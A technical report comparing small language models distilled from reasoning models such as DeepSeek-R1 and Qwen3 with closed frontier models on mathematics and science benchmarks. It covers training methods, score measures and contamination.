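# Small models distilled from reasoning models, compared with closed frontier models on hard science and mathematics tests

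## What reasoning distillation is and how a gap between models is measured

Reasoning distillation trains one language model, the student, on the written reasoning of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually very large, while the student is often small enough to run on a single graphics card. The method spread quickly after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a large reasoning model, and six smaller models it had trained on R1's output. Some small students now score close to far larger models on mathematics tests. It is harder to say how close they come to the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, because the answer depends on the test and on how the difference is expressed.

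### Parameters, tokens and traces

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are pieces of text such as short words, parts of longer words, digits and punctuation marks. The model's parameters are the numbers inside the function that training adjusts. R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for any one token. The smallest of its six students has 1.5 billion. In this report, a "small" model has at most about 35 billion parameters in total. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, whether or not its developer also publishes the data and code. The closed frontier consists of the best models that the public can use but not download.

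A language model writes by picking a token according to its probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process with the longer text. Before it answers, a reasoning model writes a reasoning trace, a long working-out with false starts and checks. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) print a trace in which a precursor of R1, partway through an equation with nested square roots, writes "Wait, wait" and goes back over its steps. On problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, and more than 18,000 on the hardest ones. R1 solved 61.8% of all the problems. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without such traces, wrote 711 tokens per problem and solved 24.7%. The two models differ in other ways too, but length itself matters because every token in a trace becomes input for the next, so a longer trace involves more computation.

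### Training a student on a teacher's traces

DeepSeek's recipe is still the basic one. The team collected a large set of problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, whose answers it could check. An intermediate version of R1 served as the teacher and wrote several responses to each problem. The team kept only correct responses that were readable and didn't mix languages. That left about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which the team added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other general matters. The examples average 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. The team then trained existing open models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family on this set for two or three passes.

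The last step is supervised fine-tuning. The student receives a problem and the teacher's trace up to some point, and gives its probabilities for the next token. Training then changes the parameters so that the token the teacher actually wrote becomes more likely. The quantity that training pushes down, the loss, is the average negative log-probability of the teacher's tokens:

L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(rₜ | q, r₁ … rₜ₋₁)

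Here q is the problem, r₁ to r_T are the T tokens of the trace, and p is the student's probability. Some papers, including *MI-Distillation* (2026), use the sum without dividing by T.

Suppose a trace has three tokens, to which the student gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The negative natural logarithms are 0.22, 0.69 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, 1.07. If the third token is "Wait", at a point where the student would have carried on, that token accounts for over 70% of the loss. Training therefore adjusts the student most strongly there, which is how it learns the habit of stopping to check. If the probabilities later rise to 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, the loss falls to 0.46.

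This formula doesn't take into account whether the answer is right. Only the earlier filter does, and it checks only how a trace ends, so a trace that reaches the right number by a bad argument can get through. The formula also gives unnecessary steps the same weight as key ones, and students can pick up the teacher's wordiness, as *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) points out. Finally, the student trains only on the teacher's text, so it never practises on text containing its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this last problem by having the student write the text and using the teacher's token probabilities to correct it.

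Plain fine-tuning on traces needs only the teacher's text, which is a great practical advantage. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) contrasts it with training a student to match the teacher's whole probability distribution at each token, which requires access to the teacher's internals.

### Reinforcement learning, and what "distilled" usually means

R1 itself learned to reason mainly by reinforcement learning on its own attempts. DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts at each question, and an automatic check rewarded those with the correct answer. The training algorithm then scored each attempt relative to its group by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right and only the reward for correctness is counted, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training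 makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely.

If all 16 attempts fail, none scores above the rest and the model learns nothing from the question, which will happen often with a weak model. Guo and colleagues got no meaningful improvement on competition problems from their first attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, which they say fell into repetition when their answers grew long. A later run on a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics did improve, so size alone does not determine whether this training works. Distillation also provides more information per example, because a teacher's trace corrects the student at every token, while a reward is one number for a whole attempt.

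DeepSeek trained its six students without reinforcement learning to show what distillation does alone, and said that adding it could raise their scores substantially. Most strong small models since then have used both, in some order. Large models combine them too. According to Hugging Face, DeepSeek made DeepSeek-V4 by fine-tuning specialist models, improving each with reinforcement learning, and then distilling them into a single model. Models described as "distilled" have therefore rarely been trained by distillation alone, and it is hard to tell from a finished model's score how much of it came from imitation.

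Measuring the effect of distillation requires testing the student model before and after training. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) had a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model answer almost 6,000 questions drawn from mathematics papers, then fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter one on the answers. The student gained 2.8 percentage points on new research-level questions with a definite answer, and 10.6 points at telling true mathematical claims from false ones. Its reasoning also became much shorter.

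### The tests

Most of the scores below are pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt, usually averaged over repeated runs. Sampling many attempts and choosing among the answers is a form of test-time scaling, and it can change a score considerably. R1's score on one competition rose from 79.8% to 86.7% when Guo and colleagues took the majority answer among 64 attempts. One model's pass@1 score is therefore not comparable with another model's majority-vote score.

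The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong American high-school students, set by the Mathematical Association of America. Each year it has two papers of 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number. The Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) is another high-school contest. It is generally harder, and its answers are often fractions or radicals, so graders of model output accept any mathematically equivalent form, as *USA* (2026) describes. Both contests publish their problems, and both test almost entirely reasoning because they require only modest knowledge.

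Once a test is published, its problems or answers may end up in a model's training data, which is called contamination. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, found strong signs of it for AIME 2024. They test models on new contests as they appear, with four answers per problem. Thirty problems is a small sample, however, and each one is worth 3.3 points. By their formula, a score of 90% on 120 answers has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points either way. The margin for a new set of problems is probably wider, because four answers to the same problem tend to be right or wrong together.

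IMO-AnswerBench, from Google DeepMind, has 400 short-answer problems from past olympiads, some as difficult as the hardest at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, had experts and language models alter the problems, for instance by changing numbers or adding irrelevant material, so that remembering the originals would help less. Every model tested did worse on the altered versions. The problems are public, and a Gemini model grades the answers. This benchmark also mostly tests reasoning.

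GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists who have or are working towards a doctorate. They come from a larger set and are questions that two other experts answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong. Each has four options, so guessing yields 25% on average. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts scored 65% on the larger set, while non-experts scored 34% after spending more than half an hour on average with web access. The questions are public and require both specialist knowledge and several steps of reasoning.

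Humanity's Last Exam is a broader test, with 2,500 public questions that the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI gathered from nearly 1,000 academics and other experts. They kept only questions that leading models of the time had failed, and they hold back a further private set to detect overfitting. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and a language model marks the answers against a key. The mathematics questions mostly test reasoning, but others require very specific knowledge. For example, one sample question in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) asks how many paired tendons a certain small bone in hummingbirds supports. A model that hasn't learned the anatomy can't work out that number by reasoning.

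FrontierMath is a set of 338 original problems that mathematicians wrote for the research group Epoch AI. They range from undergraduate to research level, and a typical one takes a specialist hours. The model submits a short Python function that returns the answer, and a program checks it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* states that twelve of the problems are public, that OpenAI paid for the test and has exclusive access to part of it, and that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, in the earlier version, OpenAI had access to all 290 problems in the three lower tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. The problems require reasoning that depends on knowing a lot of advanced mathematics.

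### Points, errors and months

The simplest measure of a gap is the point gap, the difference between two models' scores on the same test. Other measures compare what the two models still get wrong, or give the lag between a closed model first reaching a score and an open model reaching it. These measures can lead to very different conclusions about the same pair of models.

In autumn 2026, the best open model in the comparison by Dekoninck and colleagues, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 54.3% on a set of research-level mathematics tests, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 80.6%. Kimi trailed by 26 points, but its score fell between those of two earlier OpenAI models, which puts it only four to six months behind. A 26-point gap amounts to so few months because the top score had risen from just under 20% in about a year, or roughly five points a month.

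On GPQA Diamond, by contrast, a gap can be small in points but long in time. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierScience*, report 92% for GPT-5.2, a closed model from late 2025, and Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra first, at 96.3%. An open model that first reached 92% in December 2026 would be only about four points below the top score, but about a year behind GPT-5.2.

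GPQA Diamond is saturated, meaning the best models score so high that they have little room to improve. The testing firm Vals AI has stopped running it on new models for this reason (*GPQA Diamond*). Scores of 95% and 97.5% look almost tied, but the first model makes twice as many errors, about ten on the 198 questions compared with five. If a task has 20 steps that must all be right, and errors are independent, success rates of 95% and 97.5% per step become 36% and 60% for the whole task.

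The error ratio is less reliable near the ceiling for two reasons. First, a gap of five questions could be due to chance in a single run. Second, some answer keys contain mistakes. If 2% of the answers in the key were wrong, and both models were marked wrong on exactly those questions, measured error rates of 5% and 2.5% would correspond to genuine error rates of 3% and 0.5%, and the true ratio would be six instead of two. The ratio is also uninformative at the bottom of the scale, because models that solve 5% and 10% of a very hard test have nearly equal error rates, though the second solves twice as much.

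### Small to large, and open to closed

A small open model may trail a closed frontier model partly because it trails the best large open model, and partly because that large model trails the closed one. OpenAI's August 2025 releases make it possible to measure the two gaps separately, since it published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, in the same week as its closed GPT-5. The numbers in the open models' names are their approximate parameter counts in billions. Balunovic and colleagues tested all three models on AIME, HMMT and two other university-run contests, BRUMO and CMIMC.

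| Contest (2025) | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5 | Points, 20b to GPT-5 | Ratio of errors, 20b to GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME | 89.2% | 90.0% | 95.0% | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| HMMT | 75.0% | 90.0% | 88.3% | 13.3 | 2.1 |
| BRUMO | 85.0% | 91.7% | 91.7% | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| CMIMC | 72.5% | 85.6% | 90.0% | 17.5 | 2.8 |
| Average | 80.4% | 89.3% | 91.3% | 10.9 | 2.3 |

The small model scores 10.9 points below GPT-5. The large open model falls between them, 8.9 points above the small model and 2.0 below GPT-5. On AIME alone, the gap between the large open model and GPT-5 is the larger of the two. The small model's gap to GPT-5 triples in points from the easiest contest to the hardest, but it makes about twice as many errors as GPT-5 throughout, so the choice of measure affects whether the gap appears to grow. All three models came out after the contests, so contamination may have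 raised any of their scores.

The gap between open and closed models can be much larger than two points. On the research-level tests of 2026 it was 26 points, even without restricting the comparison to small models. The gap also depends on which closed model is used. On IMO-AnswerBench, Luong and colleagues measured 60.8% for DeepSeek's R1 in September 2025. R1 trailed OpenAI's o3 by 0.3 points, GPT-5 by 4.8, and xAI's Grok 4, the best model generally available at the time, by 12.3. It was 19.2 points behind the Gemini model with which Google had reached gold-medal level at that year's olympiad.

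The distinction matters for distillation because the remedies differ. Better training on traces can bring a student closer to its teacher, but if the teacher is an open model 26 points behind the closed frontier model, a student that copied it perfectly would be just as far behind.

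## DeepSeek-R1's distilled models and the small Qwen3 models

Before R1, the best-known study of imitation concluded that it mostly doesn't work. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Their main training set combined about 50,000 conversations that users shared online with some 37,000 other examples. Around 70 paid raters compared the imitators with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which answer came from which, and judged the imitator's answer equal or better about 70% of the time.

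The same training didn't improve scores on tests with definite answers, and sometimes lowered them. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20% before training on the conversations and 15% afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Adding more conversations didn't help, but starting from a larger model did. The trained models had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model did so 13% of the time and the trained one 81%. The team argued that a model gets its knowledge and abilities from pre-training, the initial training on a vast body of text, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning only draws them out. They advised developers of open models to build better base models, the pre-trained models used as the starting point for fine-tuning, instead of copying closed models.

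Their own data had one exception, which suggested that imitation could work if the examples closely matched the test. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions and trained on those alone. The 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 20% to 27%, closing nearly two-thirds of the gap with ChatGPT.

### Six students and one set of traces

DeepSeek's January 2025 distillation was closer to this exception than to the main experiment. Of its 804,745 training examples, about 395,000 are in mathematics, 211,000 in programming and only about 10,000 in science. The whole set has roughly 29 times as many tokens as the largest set in the 2023 study, and most of the examples contain the teacher's working as well as its answer. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that making the set took 5,000 GPU hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) and cost only about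 $10,000.

DeepSeek trained all six student models on the same examples. Four started from Qwen2.5 models and two from Llama 3 models. The two smallest Qwen students started from versions that Alibaba had already specialised for mathematics, so the students differ in more than size.

The table compares the distilled models with their teacher, the intermediate version of R1, and with the final R1, o1 (OpenAI's leading reasoning model at the time) and the smaller o1-mini. MATH-500 has 500 competition problems, most of them easier than those on AIME. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports.

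| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% |
| Intermediate R1 (the teacher) | 74.0% | 95.9% | 70.7% |
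| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| o1 | 79.2% | 96.4% | 75.7% |

The 32-billion-parameter distilled model beat o1-mini on all three tests. It trailed o1 by 6.6 points on AIME 2024, 2.1 on MATH-500 and 13.6 on GPQA Diamond, so its gap in science was about twice its gap on AIME, the larger of the two in mathematics. Science and mathematics differ less when the models are compared by number of errors. The distilled model made 1.3 times as many errors as o1 on AIME and 1.6 times as many on both MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond.

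The teacher trailed o1 by about 5 points on both AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond. The student's gap to o1 was wider in science because it fell further behind its teacher there. It scored 8.6 points below the teacher on GPQA Diamond, or about 17 questions, but only 1.4 points below on AIME, which is less than half a problem.

A rough before-and-after comparison shows the same pattern. Alibaba's own chat model, built from the same 32-billion-parameter base as DeepSeek's distilled model, scored 18.8% on AIME 2024 and 49.5% on GPQA Diamond, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). DeepSeek's model closed 89% of the gap between those scores and o1's on AIME, but only 48% on GPQA Diamond.

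One possible reason is that science makes up just over 1% of the training examples. Another is that long reasoning raises scores less on GPQA Diamond than on AIME. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base as R1, scored 39.2% on AIME and 59.1% on GPQA Diamond, so R1's reasoning training added about 41 points on AIME and 12 on GPQA Diamond. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model from Anthropic that didn't write long traces, scored only 16.0% on AIME but beat the 32-billion-parameter student on GPQA Diamond with 65.0%. Much of a GPQA score presumably depends on knowledge that a student must already have from pre-training. That would fit the explanation Gudibande and colleagues gave in 2023.

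However, the claim that DeepSeek's students nearly matched o1 in mathematics rests on AIME 2024. AIME 2025 took place in February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek released the students, so none of them could have trained on it. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives 49.6% for the 32-billion-parameter student on that contest, 70.0% for R1 and 79.2% for o1. The student's gap to o1 was about 30 points, compared with 6.6 on the 2024 contest, and was larger than its gap in science. The new problems may have suited these models less well, or the 2024 problems may have been in the Qwen base models' pre-training data. The o1 figures are somewhat uncertain, since the Qwen Team lists 74.3% for it on AIME 2024, about 5 points below DeepSeek's figure, but an uncertainty of that size can't account for a 30-point gap.

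Increasing model size helped most among the smallest models. Going from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters added 27 points on AIME 2024, while going from 14 to 32 billion added 3. By then the student had almost reached its teacher's score, so copying the teacher could add little more. The smallest student might have done better with a weaker teacher, an effect known as the capacity gap, but DeepSeek used only one teacher, so it didn't test this.

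### Distillation against reinforcement learning on the same base

R1 learned to reason mostly by reinforcement learning, so an obvious alternative to distillation was to train the small model the same way. DeepSeek tried this on Qwen2.5-32B, the base of its 32-billion-parameter distilled model. It ran more than 10,000 training steps on mathematics, programming and science problems, with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step, or over five million attempts in total. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, 25.6 points below the distilled model, and was 7.1 points behind it on GPQA Diamond.

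DeepSeek concluded that small models trained by reinforcement learning alone need enormous computing power and may still not match distilled ones. A few months later, Mistral AI ran a similar comparison and disagreed. *Magistral* (2025) compares three versions of the company's 24-billion-parameter model Mistral Small 3. One was trained only on traces from a larger Mistral model, Magistral Medium, one only by reinforcement learning, and one on the traces and then by reinforcement learning.

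| Base model | Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B (DeepSeek) | Reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (DeepSeek) | Distillation only | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Mistral Small 3, 24B | Reinforcement learning only | 65.8% | 95.4% | 68.8% |
| Mistral Small 3, 24B | Distillation only | 65.4% | 93.2% | 63.4% |
| Mistral Small 3, 24B | Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 70.7% | 95.9% | 68.2% |

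In Mistral's experiments, distillation and reinforcement learning scored about the same on AIME 2024, and reinforcement learning scored 5.4 points higher on GPQA Diamond. Distillation scored higher on AIME 2025, by 55.6% to 51.9%, and on programming.

The two teachers were almost equally strong. Magistral Medium scored 73.6% on AIME 2024 and 70.8% on GPQA Diamond, within half a point of DeepSeek's intermediate R1 on both, so a better teacher can't explain why distillation won so clearly in DeepSeek's test. The largest difference on AIME is between the models trained by reinforcement learning alone, which scored 47.0% for DeepSeek and 65.8% for Mistral. Mistral started from a different model, one that already followed instructions, and cut a set of 699,000 mathematics problems to 38,000, mainly by removing those that a model solved either never or nearly always. A model learns nothing from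 a group of attempts that all fail or all succeed, so this filter probably made each training step much more useful. In DeepSeek's test, distillation beat one particular reinforcement learning run, which doesn't show how good such a run can get.

*Scale or Reason?* (2025) nonetheless cites both DeepSeek's and Mistral's results as evidence that distillation is better than reinforcement learning for small models. It gives average scores of 71.55 for distillation and 58.45 for reinforcement learning in DeepSeek's test, and 60.71 and 58.91 in Mistral's. But the Mistral averages include two rows of majority-vote scores, while the DeepSeek averages leave such scores out. Without those two rows, the Mistral averages are nearly equal, at 54.2 and 53.8.

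Neither company weighed the cost of training the teacher against the benefit of distillation. DeepSeek's student could learn from good traces only because DeepSeek had already run large-scale reinforcement learning on a much bigger model. Distillation is good value for anyone who wants a small model and has access to a strong teacher, particularly as one teacher can serve any number of students. It doesn't help anyone who wants to surpass the best existing teacher, which DeepSeek wrote may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

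Mistral's third version, which combined distillation with reinforcement learning, probably gave the most useful result for later practice. It scored within 3 points of Magistral Medium on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, whereas the student trained by distillation alone was 7 to 9 points behind. Adding reinforcement learning raised the student's science score by almost 5 points, even though Mistral used only mathematics and programming problems for that training. Missing knowledge therefore didn't explain all of the science gap that remained after distillation.

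### On-policy distillation

DeepSeek trained its distilled models only on text generated by R1, so they were not trained to continue text they had generated themselves. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) and *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) both call this weakness exposure bias.

If once in every 1,000 tokens a student writes something its teacher would never have written, a trace of R1's average length on competition problems would contain about nine such departures. After the first, the student is continuing a kind of text it never saw in training. Some of its training also went into continuing clever arguments it would never have begun on its own.

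In on-policy distillation, both models give probabilities for each next token of the student's own answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) gives the quantity to minimise, which in slightly different notation is:

L = E [ Σₜ KL( p_S(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ p_T(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ) ], with y drawn from p_S

Here x is the question, y is the student's text, and p_S and p_T are the probabilities of the student and the teacher. E stands for the average over many questions and texts. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

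KL(p_S ‖ p_T) = Σᵥ p_S(v) × log( p_S(v) / p_T(v) )

The sum runs over every token v that could come next, and it is zero only if the two models agree completely.

For example, suppose the student has just made a slip in its algebra and only three next tokens are possible: "So", "Wait" and "Then". The student gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the teacher gives them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the three terms are 0.78, −0.18 and 0, and the divergence is 0.61. If training shifts the student's probabilities to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the divergence drops to 0.02, and the student becomes more likely to stop and check its work after a slip like this.

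This form, with the student's probabilities first, is called the reverse divergence. Its terms are weighted by the student's probabilities, so the penalty is large when the student gives high probability to a token that the teacher finds very unlikely, and small when it gives low probability to something the teacher might have written. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) explains that fine-tuning on traces corresponds to the forward divergence, which penalises the student for giving low probability to any token in the teacher's traces. A small student can't reproduce everything that a large teacher can write, so the reverse divergence is a more realistic objective for it.

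The method has two limitations. First, it needs the teacher's token probabilities, which services that sell access to closed models generally do not provide in full. It can therefore bring a small open model closer to a large open one, but it does not directly narrow the gap to closed frontier models. Second, the teacher normally receives only the question and the student's text. If that text contains an error, the teacher's probabilities may favour continuing from the error instead of fixing it, so some versions also give the teacher a correct solution.

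### The small Qwen3 models

Alibaba used on-policy distillation for most of its Qwen3 family, released in 2025. It trained the two largest models, with 32 and 235 billion parameters, to reason by fine-tuning them on long reasoning traces and then applying reinforcement learning. It then used them as teachers for six smaller models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. Alibaba first trained each student on text the teachers had generated, much as DeepSeek had done with its students, and then used on-policy distillation. All the models divide text into tokens in the same way, so their probabilities are easy to compare.

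The Qwen Team also compared this second phase with reinforcement learning. Both runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter student, already trained on the teachers' text, and used only mathematics and programming problems.

| Training of the 8B student | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teachers' text only | 55.0% | 42.8% | 92.4% | 55.6% | – |
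| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 94.8% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 97.0% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation did better than reinforcement learning on every test and took a tenth of the GPU hours. It led by 10 points on AIME 2025, but by only 2 on GPQA Diamond. This is a fairer comparison than DeepSeek's, since both runs started from a student that had already learned to write long traces. The GPU hours again exclude training the teacher. As Mistral's experience shows, a different reinforcement learning run might have done better.

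In *On-Policy Distillation*, the American company Thinking Machines Lab describes a replication that used the reverse KL divergence and also matched the results of reinforcement learning at a fraction of the cost. The method has since spread to the training of large models, where Hugging Face notes that the teachers are usually specialised copies of the same model and no bigger than the student. NVIDIA used more than ten such teachers for its Nemotron 3 Ultra.

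The Qwen Team also claims that distillation expands the range of problems a student can solve, whereas reinforcement learning only makes it more reliable. The evidence is pass@64, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning left this at 90.0% on AIME 2024 and 83.3% on AIME 2025, while on-policy distillation raised it to 93.3% and 86.7%. This is very weak evidence, because each contest has 30 problems and each gain is therefore only one extra problem.

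*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) provides better support. It compares DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student with the base model it came from. The student solved clearly more problems, however many attempts the models were given. Reinforcement learning on the same base model did not produce a similar increase in the range of problems it could solve. The comparison covers only one distilled model, but it suggests that fine-tuning on traces can teach a student new ways of working, not just draw out abilities the base model already had.

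Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token, while Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion and uses 22 billion. The comparison below covers the finished Qwen3 models, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest closed model in the Qwen Team's tables.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10.7% | 15.1% | 27.9% |
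| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3% | 36.8% | 40.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.8% | 65.6% | 55.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.0% | 67.3% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.3% | 70.4% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.4% | 70.9% | 65.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 49.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (a teacher) | 85.7% | 81.5% | 71.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.0% | 86.7% | 84.0% |

Qwen3-4B has an eighth of the parameters of DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model. It scored 16 points higher on AIME 2025 (65.6% against 49.6%) but 6 points lower on GPQA Diamond (55.9% against 62.1%). This suggests that a few billion parameters are enough to learn the methods of competition mathematics, but that storing the facts of chemistry and biology takes more. Within the Qwen3 family, too, going from 4 to 14 billion parameters added 8 points on GPQA Diamond and only 5 on AIME 2025.

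Qwen3-8B matched DeepSeek's student on GPQA Diamond with a quarter of the parameters, so size doesn't fully explain the results. The Qwen3 models had better pre-training, on 36 trillion tokens, including a stage of about 5 trillion with extra science, programming and reasoning text. The Qwen Team estimated that its 4-billion-parameter base model was about as good as the previous generation's 7-billion-parameter one. Some of the progress between January 2025 and Qwen3 therefore came from improving the base models, as Gudibande and colleagues had recommended. Qwen3's lead on AIME 2025 may also be somewhat inflated, since Qwen3 came out after that contest and DeepSeek's students came out before it.

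The table also shows the gap between small and large open models separately from the gap between open and closed models. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-30B-A3B trailed the largest Qwen3 model by 10.6 points, and that model trailed Gemini 2.5 Pro by 5.2, for a total gap of 15.8 points. On GPQA Diamond, the total gap was 18.2 points, with 5.3 between the two Qwen3 models and 12.9 between the larger one and Gemini. Better distillation could have closed up to two-thirds of the total gap in mathematics but less than a third of the gap in science, and closing the rest would have required a better teacher.

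All these scores are now out of date. In tests by Balunovic and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, scored about 18 points higher on AIME 2025 than Qwen3-30B-A3B and 40 points higher than DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model.

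## Experiments on how much long reasoning a small model can learn

DeepSeek's experiment did not show whether its smallest students would have learned more from a weaker teacher or from shorter traces. Later experiments varied the student, the teacher or the traces and kept the rest fixed. A widely cited one from February 2025 reported discouraging results for small models, but researchers have since disputed how much it shows.

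### Short traces and weaker teachers

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten chat models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on solutions to competition problems from the MATH training set. To test the effect of solution length, they compared training on long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, with training on short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same size. To test the effect of teacher size, they compared chat models with 72 and 3 billion parameters as teachers. They kept only problems that both teachers in a comparison had solved, about 5,400 for length and 4,500 for size. The scores below are averages over five mathematics tests, from grade-school word problems to AIME 2024.

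| Student | Long traces | Short traces | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8% | 19.5% | 16.9% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0% | 34.2% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3% | 43.4% | 39.7% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9% | 47.2% | 48.9% | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2% | 54.3% | 52.9% | 49.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0% | 59.3% | 59.5% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8% | 19.5% | 16.5% | 18.5% |
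| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5% | 33.1% | 32.8% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2% | 31.5% | 25.6% | 25.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2% | 54.3% | 57.6% | 53.3% |

Every student with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better when trained on short traces, and every larger one did better when trained on long traces. The size of the teacher mattered less. Only the three smallest students did better with the 3-billion-parameter teacher, by 0.8 to 3.5 points.

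Some of these differences are too small to rely on. Each student answered each question once, and AIME 2024 counts for a fifth of the average but has only 30 problems. Qwen2.5-3B scored 3.1 points higher with short traces than with long ones, and 1.3 of those points come from two AIME problems.

Li and colleagues addressed this by mixing the training data. In one mix, a fifth of the solutions were long traces and the rest were short. In the other, a fifth came from the large teacher and the rest from the small one. The short or small-teacher solutions should keep the training text close to what the student already generates, while the others expose it to more elaborate reasoning. With long and short traces mixed, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 45.9%, higher than with either kind alone. Llama-3.2-3B also improved, to 35.1%.

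### The missing baseline

In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) object that Li and colleagues compared the trained students only with each other. They repeated the Qwen experiments with the same data and training settings, but also tested the students before training. In most cases, distillation had made the student worse, so the "better" teacher was often just the one that did less damage. The students were chat models that already had substantial mathematical ability, which fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can impair.

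The objection also applies to the mixed-data remedy. Li and colleagues updated the parameters after every 20 examples in their mixed runs, but after every 2 in their ordinary runs. With the same number of passes over the data, the mixed runs therefore made a tenth as many updates, which may have done less harm. When Kajitsuka and colleagues used the larger batches for ordinary distillation from the large teacher, it worked as well as the mixture or better. But their student had 7 billion parameters, while Li and colleagues had tested the remedy on students with 3 billion, so the result casts doubt on the remedy without refuting it.

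A further objection is that Li and colleagues kept only problems that both teachers solved. This makes sense for isolating the quality of the explanations, but it removes an advantage of a stronger teacher, which solves more problems, including harder ones, and so provides more correct traces. Someone choosing a teacher in practice would use all of its correct traces.

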